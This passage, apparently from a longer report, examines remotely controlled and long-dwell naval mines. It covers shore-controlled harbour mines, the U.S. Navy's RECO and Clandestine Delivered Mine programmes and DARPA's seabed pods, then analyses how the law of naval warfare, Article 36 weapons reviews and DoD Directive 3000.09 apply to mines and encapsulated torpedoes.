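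A mine that fired only at warships would have spared the ferries, but at Corfu it would still have fired at *Saumarez* and *Volage*, which were warships passing lawfully through a strait in peacetime. Their magnetism and noise would have been much the same in war, so a sensor could not have used them to tell the two situations apart.

The Red Sea clearance also turned up mines from earlier wars. French crews found ten influence mines so thickly covered in marine growth that they must have dated from the Arab–Israeli wars, and *Gavinton* destroyed a German mine from the Second World War. In all, the search found 11 old mines, probably with dead batteries, and only one new one.

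In April 1985 the freighter *Mariner II* sank in the Red Sea with 14,000 tons of steel after its captain reported an explosion. All the crew survived. Lloyd's shipping intelligence unit blamed a mine, but shipping sources in Saudi Arabia disagreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). If a mine from the previous summer sank the ship, that mine had stayed live for about nine months. A more selective sensor might have spared a freighter, but only a shutdown timer, an order to disarm or a clearance crew could have ended the danger to every ship.

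## Arming and disarming by remote command, from shore cables to DARPA's seabed pods

A disarm order makes a minefield safe only if every mine receives it. Armies that mined their own harbours sent orders through electric cables. A navy that mines distant waters has to send them by sound, and the U.S. Navy has worked on this on and off since about 2000.

### Harbour mines on a cable

The US Army protected American ports with controlled mines. A 1930 Army manual, cited in the Coast Defense Study Group's *Coast Artillery*, describes the mine as a watertight steel case that floated at a set depth on a mooring rope and was connected electrically to the shore. The mine could not fire until an observer on shore completed the circuit (Bagby, *Naval Mining and Naval Mines*, 1925).

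When a ship struck a mine, a signal reached the shore station and the operator fired a moment later. Observers could also track a ship so that the operator could fire once it was close enough for the explosion to damage it. Either way, someone could identify the ship first, so the same mines could let a fishing boat cross safely and later sink a cruiser.

Shore-controlled mines did not require an operator to judge each ship. According to the National Park Service's *Controlled Submarine Mines*, a control board, contact or a ship's magnetism could fire the seabed mines in Boston Harbor. If an operator completed the circuit in advance, perhaps on a foggy night, such a mine would presumably have fired at the first ship that met its settings, as any influence mine does.

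These minefields took a lot of work to run. By 1945 San Francisco had 37 groups of 13 mines, or 481 in all, according to the California Military Museum's *Historic California Posts, Camps, Stations and Airfields*. Soldiers in Boston monitored their groups from three islands, and crews had to check and maintain the mines regularly. Observers also had to see the ships or track them some other way.

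The main limit was the cable, which tied the mines to a shore that the army held, so they could close San Francisco but not Haiphong. The California Military Museum says air power made shore-controlled mines obsolete in American defence, presumably because bombers could fly over the mines to attack a port.

If the cable was cut, operators on shore could no longer fire the mine. The defender might then fail to sink an enemy ship, but the break did not endanger passing ships. An acoustic link can fail in the same harmless way, but only if the designer builds it to.

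### An order sent by sound

In January 2016 the U.S. Navy asked small companies to design a wireless link for minefields in shallow water. The request, Navy SBIR's *Shallow Water Communications for Mine Warfare* (2016), describes a link that would let a commander turn the mines on or off, or change which targets they attack. It specifies a range of at least 1,000 metres and an underwater source for the orders.

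A kilometre is a short distance for a minefield, so the sender could bring a vessel close to each group of mines, or the mines could pass the order along. If an order has to travel through a chain of ten links that each work 95 per cent of the time, it reaches the far end only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). A second, independent chain would raise that to about 84 per cent, but a storm that drowned out one chain would probably drown out the other too.

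Shallow water is especially difficult because waves, bubbles and wind add noise. A louder signal helps but uses more power. Navy SBIR mentions that an earlier project sent messages by magnetic induction, in which a changing magnetic field carries the signal, but the signal weakened too quickly with distance for a two-way link. Listening also uses power. A receiver that listens for one minute in every hour uses about a sixtieth of the energy of one that listens constantly, but an urgent order to stop may have to wait almost an hour.

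The mine also has to reject orders from anyone except its owner, so the Navy asked for encryption. Encryption alone doesn't stop an enemy from recording a genuine order and playing it back later. Each order therefore needs something that makes it valid only once, such as a number the mine will not accept twice. Because the mines stay in the water for months, an enemy who recovers one has time to study it. If every mine in the field uses the same secret code, that one mine may compromise all of them.

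The Navy wanted each mine to confirm the order and report its status. Suppose a commander orders 100 mines to shut down, and each message has a 90 per cent chance of getting through in either direction. On average, 90 mines receive the order and 81 of their replies get back. The commander hears nothing from the other 19. Nine of these have shut down and ten are still live, but the commander can't tell which. Repeating the order soon solves this if temporary noise caused the failures, but not if a mine's receiver has flooded.

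A reply from the mine's electronics shows only that the order arrived, and a fault further along could still leave the charge able to explode. Navy SBIR estimates that remote shutdown could save up to $100,000 per mine in clearance and other lifetime costs. That looks optimistic, since the savings depend on how far the navy trusts the replies. At Haiphong in 1973, the Americans had good reason to think that most of their mines had expired, but they still swept the channel and sent a test ship through it.

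Replies can also reveal the mines to an enemy. The Navy asked for signals that would be hard to detect or intercept, but a mine that never transmits is even harder to find by listening. During a war, a commander may therefore prefer to send orders without receiving a reply. After a ceasefire, replies can help clearance crews find the mines.

### The Navy's remote control programme

The U.S. Navy called its project to control mines remotely RECO. According to *Mine Warfare Programs*, a Navy programme guide from the late 1990s, the Navy planned to start research and development in fiscal year 2000, and the work began that year. According to the Navy's *Mine Development* (2001), a budget document, engineers were to finish designing a one-way link the following year and build test models. With a one-way link, a commander could send an order but the mines could not confirm it.

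RECO had very little money. The Navy's whole mine development programme received $3.3 million in fiscal 2000, which covered both RECO and a new mine that a submarine would launch from a distance. The programme's funding fell to $1.6 million in 2001, after a cut that removed about $315,000 of extra money for RECO, and the Navy requested nothing for 2002.

The budget document attributes the loss of the 2002 money to the end of the submarine-launched mine, which the Navy had cancelled because Australia did not take part. It gives no separate reason for stopping RECO and reports no technical failure. RECO was most likely stopped because it was a low priority. The 2001 National Academies Press study found that mine warfare ranked low in the Navy's budget and that laying mines ranked lowest within mine warfare.

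The committee thought remote control critical for dealing with policy and legal concerns and for using mines in a crisis. It described functions ranging from switching a mine on or off and sterilising it to adjusting its target signatures as new intelligence arrived. Either a person or an automatic central controller could operate these controls. An automatic controller would provide remote control only in a limited sense, because the order to arm might come from another machine.

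Another chapter of the National Research Council's *Naval Mine Warfare* (2001) predicts that remote control and surveillance of minefields would make American mining more common. The additional mining could offset the safety gains from remote control. If remote control halved the danger from each minefield but led navies to lay three times as many, the total danger would rise by half.

### When no signal comes

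The designer of a remote-controlled mine has to choose what it does when it receives no command. It can stay safe until someone orders it to arm, or stay armed until someone orders it to stop. The choice determines who bears the consequences of a failure.

| What goes wrong | Safe until ordered to arm | Armed until ordered to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The order never arrives | The minelayer has fewer working mines | Ships remain in danger after the navy meant to stop |
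| The enemy jams the link | The minefield may never become active | The minefield stays active |
| The mine accepts a forged order | Ships are in danger before the navy has decided to attack | The minelayer loses the use of the mine |

Suppose again that nine orders in ten get through. If 100 mines are waiting for an order to arm, about 90 will do so. The navy can lay 111 to get about 100 armed, at a cost it can calculate in advance. If 100 armed mines are waiting for an order to stop, about ten will stay live, and laying more mines would increase that number. The live mines endanger fishermen, merchant crews and minesweepers, who had no say in the design.

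Navies still have a serious reason to want mines that stay armed unless ordered to disarm. If mines need a sound signal to arm, their failures may not be independent, because an enemy who jams the signal at the start of a war could disable every mine at once. A barrier that works 90 per cent of the time on average may therefore work almost perfectly in an exercise and not at all in a surprise attack. Keeping the mines armed by default removes this weakness, since an enemy gains nothing by jamming an order that makes his own ships safer.

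The safe default protects other ships only until the mine is ordered to arm. After that, a mine with no shutdown timer needs a second order to make it safe, and losing that order endangers ships just as it does under the armed default.

A third design avoids much of this problem. Each order could keep the mine armed for, say, two weeks, after which the mine would return to the safe state unless another order arrived. If orders stopped because the war ended or the navy lost its ships, the whole minefield would become safe within two weeks, provided the clocks and fuzes worked. The navy would have to send a vessel or use a relay every two weeks to keep the mines armed, which might reveal where they were.

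Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on whether the mine can arm again. Keeping a mine active for six months under this scheme takes one arming order and 12 renewals. If each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of arriving and a missed one shuts the mine down for good, only about 28 per cent of the mines will last the six months (0.9¹²). If a missed renewal only makes the mine safe until the next order arrives, about 90 per cent of them will be active at any time. A fuze that can arm and disarm repeatedly would therefore let a navy choose the safer default with far fewer mines out of action.

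### Upward Falling Payloads

In January 2013 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a programme for pods that would lie on the deep seabed for years and rise on command. DARPA's *Falling Up* (2013) presents the pods as a way to get equipment to distant waters that the Navy had too few ships to cover.

The design had three parts, according to SIGNAL's *Falling Up* (2016): a "riser" tube that could survive the pressure and come to the surface; a payload inside it, such as a small drone or a sensor buoy; and a communications system to trigger the riser from far away. According to DARPA's *Upward Falling Payloads*, nearly half of the world's oceans are more than 4 kilometres deep, where the pressure is about 400 times that at the surface. DARPA saw the depth as protection, because recovering a pod would cost an enemy far more than making and placing one cost the United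 States. The same cost would discourage the United States from collecting pods it no longer needed.

SIGNAL describes operators waking the pods from hundreds of miles away. Over 300 miles, a sound signal takes more than five minutes to arrive and carries very little data. That is too slow for an operator to approve an attack on a passing ship, but waking a pod requires only one short message and no picture of what is near it.

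DARPA described the pods as "nonlethal" in its March release, *Upward falling payloads advances deep-sea payload technology* (2014). Popular Science's *DARPA Wants “Upward Falling” Robots That Can Hide On The Seafloor* (2013) reports that the agency wanted ideas for remote sensing, electronic warfare and networking, not weapons. The pod could physically carry a weapon, though. Fox News' *The Navy's new ultimate element of surprise?* describes a capsule 15 feet high and suggests that it might hold one for a surprise attack. This was the columnist's idea, and it conflicts with DARPA's description.

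The first phase supported more than ten studies and designs, and a second was about to begin when DARPA published its 2014 release. The evidence about what came of the programme is weaker. In May 2016 The Washington Times quoted the defence writer Allison Barrie, to whom DARPA had shown the pod, as saying that the agency had achieved what people thought impossible and that someone could activate the pod "from anywhere in the world". In the quoted remarks, she gave no depth, number of trials or time under water, which matters because a pod that rises after a week may still fail after five years. Activating a pod from anywhere would also require some kind of relay, because no single sound source can reach a small receiver reliably in every ocean.

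A dormant pod starts its ascent as soon as it receives the order, so whoever sends the order can take account of the situation that day. Arming a controllable mine instead starts another wait, which may last for months and end with an attack on a ship that nobody had in mind when they gave the order. A pod that never receives an order stays on the seabed and eventually becomes debris.

The pod also releases its payload at the surface, where radio works, so an operator could watch through a drone's camera and call the drone back. This is impossible with a mine that explodes beneath a hull. A navy that put a weapon in such a pod could keep a person in control of each attack, though it would not have to. A weapon that chose its own target after leaving the pod would raise the same questions as a torpedo leaving CAPTOR's capsule, with the important difference that a person would have ordered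 its release.

### Remote control returns to the minefield

The U.S. Navy had returned to remote-controlled mines before DARPA announced its pods. The Navy's *Mine and Expeditionary Warfare Applied Research* (2009) included plans to develop concepts for "semi-autonomous and remote controlled" mines. *Mine Development* (2017), a Navy budget document, reports a successful in-water test of remote minefield control in fiscal 2016. It does not give the number of mines, the distance or how many commands failed to arrive, so it shows that remote control can work but reveals little about how reliably.

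The Navy planned to use the technology in the Clandestine Delivered Mine, a bottom mine that an unmanned underwater vehicle would lay. It also planned an encapsulated weapon that a commander could activate, deactivate or set to attack different targets. The ability to change targets could make a long-dwell weapon safer or more dangerous. A commander could set it to ignore a type of ship that neutral countries had begun to use, but could also add merchant ships to its targets months after lawyers had approved the original settings.

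To be switched off safely by remote command, a mine needs a fuze that can be disarmed as well as a radio or sonar receiver. If software only makes the mine ignore its sensors, the fuze remains armed and a fault might still fire it. The U.S. Navy's *Mine Development* (2019) therefore included plans for a reversible fuze, which could arm and disarm on command. Engineers were to finish its design and test its reliability in fiscal 2020. The plans also included a network between the mines, using commercial equipment modified to make its signals more reliable and harder for an enemy to detect.

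Security work seems to have fallen behind. In the 2017 document, the Navy planned to begin analysing the cyber security of the mine's remote control that year, and in the 2019 document it planned to begin the same analysis in 2019. The Navy may have copied the wording from year to year, but the rest of the schedule slipped too. In 2017 it expected to finish the second version of the mine, which would add remote control, by late 2021. Two years later, it had scheduled work on the fuze and communications into 2023, and a further update to communications and security until late 2024.

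Marine Technology News' *The Role of Advanced Sea Mines in Future Conflicts* (2023) says little is known about the Clandestine Delivered Mine and relies on budget documents to claim that it can receive acoustic commands. It also says that Hammerhead can communicate, but doesn't specify whether a message can disarm it. The Navy's fiscal 2025 request of $79.4 million for mine development included the Clandestine Delivered Mine, according to HigherGov's *Mine Development*. The request does not establish that a mine in service can be stopped by remote command, because the Navy developed the first version without remote control.

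## Mine, torpedo or warship under the law of naval warfare, 1994 to 2023

Whether a mine is armed or still waiting for an order affects where a navy may lay it and whom the navy must warn. Most of these rules are unwritten. The only treaty on naval mines, the 1907 Hague convention, covers contact mines, so lawyers have had to look elsewhere for rules on influence mines and encapsulated torpedoes.

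### From contact mines to all mines

They rely mainly on custom, the rules that states follow consistently because they believe the law requires it. *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Nasu and Letts, 2020) describes a demanding test for a new custom, which requires state practice to be extensive, widespread and virtually uniform.

Sweden proposed a modern treaty on naval mines, but few states supported it. A group of specialists instead wrote down what they took customary law to be in the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*, which the International Institute of Humanitarian Law completed in 1994. According to the ICRC's *The humanity compass* (2025), 150 experts and observers supported the work. The manual defines a mine as an explosive device laid in the water, or on or under the seabed, to damage, sink or deter ships.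 This definition includes influence mines because it does not depend on how the device detects a ship.

Letts lists four principles that the manual draws from the 1907 convention and from custom. A navy may use mines only for a legitimate military purpose. It must keep some control over them, be able to make them safe if it loses control, or both. It must announce its minefields, and it must record where they are so that someone can clear them after the war.

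That "and/or" matters greatly for a weapon that nobody can reach, because a navy that must do both needs a working link to every mine. If only one is required, a shutdown timer or a switch that responds to a broken mooring may be enough.

The evidence that customary law now extends the old restrictions to all mines is thinner than the manuals suggest. Nasu and Letts cite two judgments of the International Court of Justice, the manuals of three countries (the United States, Britain and Germany), the San Remo Manual and academic writing. Their footnote may not be exhaustive, but three countries are a small sample of the world's navies. The two judgments, Corfu Channel and Nicaragua, concern minefields that nobody announced. The judges condemned the failure to warn, which supports the duty to warn, but the cases are hardly examples of states performing that duty.

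The Sanremo institute says its manual has shaped national manuals around the world, so a lawyer who cites a national manual in support of a San Remo rule may be counting one opinion twice. Still, a government that puts a rule in its own manual is telling its officers to follow it, wherever the wording came from.

Robertson's *Modern Technology and the Law of Armed Conflict at Sea* gives a good reason to expect some of the rules to hold. States accepted the 1907 limits on stray mines and torpedoes because strays endangered their own ships too and they already had the technology to comply. The same self-interest does not support the duty to announce a minefield, because the announcement helps the enemy.

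Lawyers also disagree about how far the modern rules protecting civilians apply at sea. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, limits most of those rules to fighting that may affect civilians on land. Some scholars concluded that the protocol did not regulate naval mines, while another, Elmar Rauch, feared it would make effective mining almost impossible. Letts takes a middle position, arguing that much of the protocol reflects customary law, which binds navies anyway. The San Remo experts also borrowed from the protocol. Dahl (2026), in *International Military Manuals as Sources of Law or Guidance for Best Practice*, writes that it was "taken for granted" that such general rules could apply more widely. That assumption may be sensible, but it does not show that navies had been following the rules.

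The *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (2023), written by nine specialists for the U.S. Naval War College, is a more recent attempt to state the law. It was meant to describe existing law without proposing changes. Fink (2025), in *The Newport Manual*, calls the older San Remo Manual authoritative but partly outdated. In Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), James Kraska, one of the nine, says that the manual helps align legal policy among the US Navy and its allies. The manual is therefore good evidence of what those navies accept, but weaker evidence of what China or Iran accepts. A second edition replaced it in 2025, but Kraska's summary of the revisions mentions no change to the rules on mines.

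Work on a new San Remo Manual began in 2019, but the Covid-19 pandemic soon disrupted it, according to IIHL's *San Remo Manual launching the drafting phase of the project*. The University of Adelaide's *Update to the San Remo Manual*, written by one of the teams involved, describes the 1994 text as sometimes self-contradictory or unclear. The experts first met in September 2025, with 52 participants, according to IIHL's *Newsletter N. 104* (2025). The original manual took six years to write, so it may stay in use for some time.

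### What each class would mean

Nasu and Letts examine what they call lethal autonomous maritime systems, which are weapons that can navigate by themselves and destroy something. They work out what would follow from classing these systems as warships, torpedoes or mines, without arguing for any of the three.

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship is a ship of a state's armed forces with national markings, a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. On a plain reading, this excludes anything without people aboard. Nasu and Letts reply that the definition comes from 1907 rules on converting merchant ships into warships, when nobody was thinking about uncrewed craft.

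The US and Newport manuals both accept that an officer and crew can operate a warship remotely. *From technology to law*, an article on sea drones, disagrees, partly because the crew requirement arose to distinguish state vessels from privateers, which were licensed private raiders. That history seems a weak reason to insist on people aboard, since a naval crew ashore is also under the state's control. The treaty's words, "manned by a crew", are a better argument for requiring people aboard.

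Warship status would bring few benefits to a weapon that waits in one place. Warships have a right of innocent passage through foreign territorial seas, but they must keep moving, and underwater vehicles must travel on the surface and show their flag. A capsule on the seabed meets none of these conditions. Mines and torpedoes have no right of passage. A navy that leaves one in another state's territorial sea without consent violates that state's sovereignty, and leaving a large number could amount to an unlawful use of force. Nasu and Letts think the coastal state might seize an autonomous system it found there, or even destroy it and claim self-defence.

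In wartime, only warships may attack enemy vessels, search merchant ships or enforce a blockade. A mine does not have to be a warship, because the state that lays it exercises these rights. If a device counted as a ship but not as a warship, however, Nasu and Letts think a navy could generally use it only from a warship that kept enough control over it. That control would be hard to show for a device the warship had left behind two months earlier.

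Classification also matters to anyone who removes the device. An attack on a warship can entitle its owner to respond in self-defence. According to *From technology to law*, destroying a weapon would not in itself give its owner that right, although it might still be an unlawful use of force. A crew clearing a capsule is therefore less likely to start a war if both sides regard it as a mine rather than a warship.

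Targeting law applies in every case. In *Use of Naval Mines During an International Armed Conflict*, Pedrozo (2024) treats using a mine against a military objective as an attack, subject to the same rules as other attacks. Nasu and Letts give the example of an autonomous system monitoring a shipping lane used by both merchant ships and enemy warships. Using it there would be unlawful if it could not limit its attacks to military targets.

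### The capsule and the torpedo

Nasu and Letts use CAPTOR, an encapsulated torpedo, to illustrate how the old distinction between mines and torpedoes no longer holds. The most workable approach is to treat the whole weapon as a mine until it releases the torpedo, and to treat what it releases as a torpedo. While it waits, an encapsulated torpedo fits the San Remo definition of a mine. It is not plausibly a warship, even on the American view, because a moored container does not navigate.

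The 1907 rule for anchored mines, if custom extends it this far, then requires the capsule to become harmless as soon as its mooring breaks. Since the capsule itself does not explode, a mechanism must reliably stop it from releasing the torpedo. The rule adds little for a capsule that rests on the seabed, which has no mooring line to break.

Chatham House's summary of a 2014 workshop reports a possible exception for mines that can discriminate, which need not become inactive when they break loose because they should attack only lawful targets. A navy could make this argument for CAPTOR, which was meant to attack only submarines. But CAPTOR's sensors cannot stop a loose capsule from drifting. It soon leaves the area the navy has announced and the position it has recorded, and it may enter neutral waters, where states at war may not lay mines.

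The torpedo rule requires a torpedo to become harmless if it misses its target, so it would never apply to one that stays in its capsule, even if that torpedo remained live for years after the war. The duties to make mines harmless within a limited time and to remove them after the war must therefore cover both the capsule and the torpedo inside it.

Once the torpedo is running, it must become harmless when it misses. According to Nasu and Letts, this has meant in practice that it becomes harmless at the end of its run. For a homing torpedo, a miss and the end of the run can be minutes apart. Suppose a CAPTOR torpedo passes its target three minutes into an eight-and-a-half-minute run. If that pass counts as a miss, the torpedo must become harmless immediately. If the rule takes effect only at the end of the run, the torpedo can search for another five and a half minutes, covering about 2.6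 nautical miles at 28 knots, and might find a different vessel.

The end of the run is an easier test to build into a weapon than a miss, because a clock or an empty battery can mark the end. It is also easier to apply to a torpedo that must search for a target, because at first the torpedo has nothing to miss. But this test protects other vessels only because a torpedo's run is short. An underwater vehicle that travels at 3 knots for ten days covers 720 nautical miles. If it could abandon a chase, settle on the seabed and wait again, its run might not end for months. Nasu and Letts leave open when a self-guiding system has missed its target or completed its run.

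*From technology to law* proposes that sea drones should disable themselves within an hour after their operator loses control or oversight, and that autonomous ones should do something similar after losing contact with headquarters. This rule would suit a drone that normally has a radio link, but it would effectively ban a weapon designed to wait without one, because the weapon would shut down soon after the navy laid it. A fixed limit on running time and distance after release would leave the weapon usable and still give other vessels some protection.

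How the weapon is classified may also affect its legal review. The U.S. Marine Corps handbook excludes launch platforms from weapons reviews but includes the components a weapon needs to operate. A capsule that decides when to release the torpedo looks much more like a component than a platform.

### The American rules on laying mines

The table below gives the rules that bind all states and, where states disagree, the American position. It follows War on the Rocks for internal waters and Chatham House for the rest. Chatham House cites the 2007 edition of the same handbook; the current edition dates from March 2022. Internal waters, which include most harbours, are those on the landward side of the line from which a state measures its territorial sea.

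| Place and time | Armed mines | Controllable mines before arming |
|---|---|---|
| Own internal waters, peace | Allowed without notice | Allowed without notice |
| Own territorial sea, peace | Allowed temporarily for national security. Notify shipping, and remove the mines or make them harmless when the threat ends | Allowed, probably without notice |
| Another state's territorial sea or internal waters, peace | Only with that state's consent | Only with that state's consent |
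| International waters, peace | Only in self-defence. Stay on the scene to warn ships, and remove the mines or make them harmless promptly when the danger passes | Allowed without notice if they do not unreasonably interfere with other uses of the sea |
| International straits, peace | Prohibited | Unsettled. The American permission for international waters does not extend to straits |
| Waters of the states at war, and international waters, war | Allowed for lawful military purposes. Record positions, and give notice as soon as military needs permit. In international waters, show due regard for neutral shipping | Allowed. No notice needed if the mines are used only against military targets |
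| International straits, war | May channel neutral ships but not deny them passage | May channel neutral ships but not deny them passage |
| Neutral territorial sea or internal waters, war | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| After a war | Remove the mines or make them harmless. Clearing a former enemy's waters requires its consent | The same duty, if custom extends it to these mines |

The monitoring duty is much stricter in peacetime. A navy that lays armed mines in international waters before a war must keep ships or other forces near enough to warn approaching vessels. In wartime it may leave its mines unwatched if it gives notice.

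Not all states accept the American position on controllable mines, and some hold that no mine, controllable or not, belongs in international waters in peacetime. Their caution is understandable. Another government cannot tell by looking at a mine whether it has received its arming order, so accepting the American position means trusting both the navy's intentions and the mine's electronics.

### Giving notice of a secret weapon

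Under the American rules, a navy cannot keep armed mines secret in international waters in peacetime, because warning approaching ships would reveal the danger. It could secretly lay controllable mines there, but not in another state's territorial sea without that state's consent. Letts cites the lawyer John Norton Moore's view that secretly laying mines is as much a use of force as firing shore guns at passing warships.

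In wartime, a navy must give notice of a minefield "as soon as military exigencies permit", and Chatham House concludes that a delay is not automatically a violation. A navy could argue that it needs secrecy for as long as an enemy might enter the minefield. But by that reasoning it might not have to warn anyone until the war ended, which would defeat the purpose of a rule meant to protect neutral ships during the fighting.

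A better answer is to announce an area larger than the minefield. The 1907 convention requires notice of "danger zones", not the position of each mine. If a navy puts its weapons in 50 square nautical miles and declares 1,000 dangerous, neutral captains know what to avoid and the enemy has 20 times as much water to search. But neutral ships lose the use of all 1,000 square nautical miles, and the navy may have to provide them with a safe alternative route. If the area lies in a neutral state's exclusive economic zone, where that state controls fishing and other resources, the navy must also notify that state's government.

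A navy could claim that surface ships need no warning of a weapon like CAPTOR because it does not attack them. This is reasonable only if the weapon works as intended, and neutral submarines would still be at risk. A confidential notice to the governments that operate those submarines might protect the crews while keeping the barrier secret for longer, but the convention requires notice to shipowners as well as governments.

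Once a mine has sunk a ship, the enemy usually knows about the minefield, so secrecy is a much weaker reason not to warn shipping. If an encapsulated torpedo sinks a ship, however, the enemy may blame a submarine, and the navy that laid the weapon has an interest in letting that mistake continue. The rule does not settle whether preserving the mistake counts as a military need. If it does, the navy would not have to warn neutral ships still using those waters, even after a sinking.

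Controllable mines are the best way to reconcile secrecy with warning. A navy can lay them quietly, then announce the danger zone when it sends the arming order. Because the announcement means the first explosion won't surprise the enemy, the navy will be tempted to arm the mines and delay the notice.

Neutral states may enforce the rules by claiming compensation for damage from unlawful mines and, according to Chatham House, by clearing such mines from the high seas to protect innocent shipping. Chatham House's examples of unlawful mines include those that stay active after breaking loose, but not those that a navy has merely failed to announce. A state claiming compensation must also prove who laid the mine, a long-standing problem that secrecy makes worse.

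## Weapons reviews and autonomous weapons policy, 2012 to 2026

Most of the law on naval mines applies when a navy already has the weapon and wants to lay it. In a weapons review, a state examines whether a new weapon is lawful before acquiring or using it. The review matters more for a long-dwell weapon than for most others, because a weapon with a fault that the reviewer missed may stay on the seabed for months with nobody able to correct it.

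### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review covers every rule of international law that binds the state, so a naval reviewer should consider the rules on foreign territorial waters as well as those that protect civilians. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the article does not create an outside body to check the findings or require the state to publish them.

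Lawyers disagree about whether customary law extends this duty to states outside the protocol, such as the United States. Those who think it does argue that no state may use indiscriminate weapons, and a state can't know it is complying unless it examines the weapons it buys. The ICRC calls reviews critical for all states, but describes the duty to review new weapons as one for states that have joined the protocol. Those who disagree argue that a ban on using indiscriminate weapons doesn't require states to follow a particular review procedure. States also seldom publish their reviews, so it is hard to show the state practice needed to prove a custom.

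The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires a legal review whenever the armed services intend to acquire or modify an autonomous weapon. The review must cover domestic and international law, especially the law of war. This is weak evidence that customary international law requires such reviews, since a government may follow its own policy without believing that it is legally bound to. The United States can also change the policy on its own.

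### Judging the weapon and judging each use

A reviewer examines a weapon's normal or expected uses, while a commander has to judge one particular use. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC stresses that a weapon that is not indiscriminate by nature can still be used in an indiscriminate attack. For example, a reviewer might approve an anti-submarine weapon for the deep Atlantic, but a commander could still break the law by laying it where civilian submersibles were repairing a cable, if the weapon could not tell them from its targets.

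Before laying a mine, a commander also has to judge whether the attack is proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The advantage of a single mine is hard to state, because a barrier that keeps twenty submarines out of the Atlantic may matter far more than sinking one submarine.

According to the ICRC, ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that the military advantage of an attack comes from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. The ICRC accepts that a commander can take related strikes into account, but says the whole attack must be a finite event with defined limits. A minefield that its owner renews for as long as the war lasts hardly fits that description. A navy that counts the advantage of the whole barrier should also count the civilian harm it expects from every mine in it.

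The ICRC adds that a self-deactivation timer doesn't by itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. If a navy could feasibly use another weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, the law may require it to do so. During the Cold War, one could have asked on these grounds why a navy with attack submarines wanted to leave part of its barrier to CAPTOR. The U.S. Navy could have answered that it had too few submarines, since feasibility depends partly on military needs.

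### A review worked through

The review below is hypothetical. A navy proposes a moored capsule that would wait 90 days in deep water and release a homing torpedo at enemy submarines.

| Question | Evidence the reviewer wants | Condition in the approval |
|---|---|---|
| What is the target? | Every combination of readings that causes a release | Release only on a match with a listed enemy class |
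| How often is it wrong? | Trials of capsule and torpedo together, after months in the sea | No use in conditions that the trials did not cover |
| Where will it wait? | Water depth, charts and the torpedo's maximum run | At least five nautical miles from neutral territorial waters |
| How long will it wait? | Ageing tests and a traffic forecast for the whole period | Shutdown after 60 days |
| What else passes? | A survey of merchant ships, fishing boats and other submarines | A new survey before each laying |
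| How does it stop? | Failure tests of the timer, battery and mooring switch | Two independent ways to shut down |

Enemy warships are military objectives by nature, meaning their ordinary function makes them lawful targets. The ICRC says a weapon triggered by the signature of a type of enemy submarine is less likely to be set off by a merchant ship. But the reviewer must also consider neutral submarines, which are warships but not lawful targets. As with CAPTOR, restricting releases to listed enemy classes makes the barrier safer for neutrals but may let new enemy classes through.

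The trials have to test the torpedo's own search as well as the capsule's detection, and they should include merchant ships, whales and decoys. A report of no mistakes means little unless it gives the number of encounters, and more encounters are needed the longer the weapon will wait.

A torpedo with CAPTOR's range of 8,000 yards can travel almost four nautical miles, so a capsule laid three miles outside neutral waters could fire a torpedo into them. The five-mile condition leaves a margin of about a mile for errors in laying the capsule.

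The navy asked for 90 days, but suppose a fishing fleet arrives ten weeks after the planned laying date. A 60-day limit would end the danger before then, if the capsule shuts down as designed. This is the most dependable condition in the approval because engineers can build it into the timer. Keeping the required distance from neutral waters depends on a crew that may be working at night under threat of attack, and carrying out the new survey depends on the commander having read the approval. If the reviewer expects people to ignore a condition in wartime, the review should treat that misuse as part of the weapon's expected use.

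### Whether Directive 3000.09 covers an encapsulated torpedo

Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the 2012 version the same way. The 2023 text requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

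The 2023 directive excludes mines, as did the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). Mines should still need a legal review, because the 2023 text bases that requirement on separate directives. But the directive does not require senior officials to examine how a mine selects targets, how it might fail and how operators switch it off.

The directive's glossary does not define "mine", so an encapsulated torpedo could fall inside or outside the directive's scope. The case for leaving it outside is that such weapons are ordinarily called mines. The U.S. Navy treated CAPTOR as a mine and lists Hammerhead among its mines, and a waiting capsule fits the San Remo Manual's definition of one. CAPTOR had left service only about a decade before the 2012 directive, so if the drafters had wanted to cover mines that release torpedoes, they could easily have said so.

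The directive applies to "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection", which arguably covers the weapon because its torpedo selects a target automatically when it searches after leaving the capsule. The weapon also does not qualify as semi-autonomous, which would exempt it from senior review. That category requires an operator to have selected the individual target or a specific group, such as one flotilla. Under the glossary, a general class of target is not enough, and "enemy submarines" is a general class.

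A crew that fires a homing torpedo at a submarine it has found may be using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the navy puts the same torpedo in a capsule, the capsule releases the torpedo without anyone having selected a submarine. The directive requires senior review when a modification makes a non-autonomous weapon autonomous, so putting the torpedo in a capsule would normally require that review.

The directive's wording alone more strongly supports excluding encapsulated torpedoes, because the word "mines" has no qualification. But the directive aims to reduce failures that lead to unintended attacks, which is a reason to cover these weapons, since an encapsulated torpedo can make such an attack miles from where the navy left it. A Department of Defense working group advises whether a particular weapon needs the senior review, so officials can settle the question for one weapon without rewriting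 the directive.

The classification would matter because a capsule might have difficulty passing review. Before the weapon is fielded, officials must verify that it gives operators transparent feedback on its status and clear procedures for deactivating it. Tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Once a capsule without a communications link has been laid, operators cannot check its status or deactivate it, and engineers cannot reprogram it. An acoustic link could meet some of these requirements if it carried replies from the capsule as well as orders to it.

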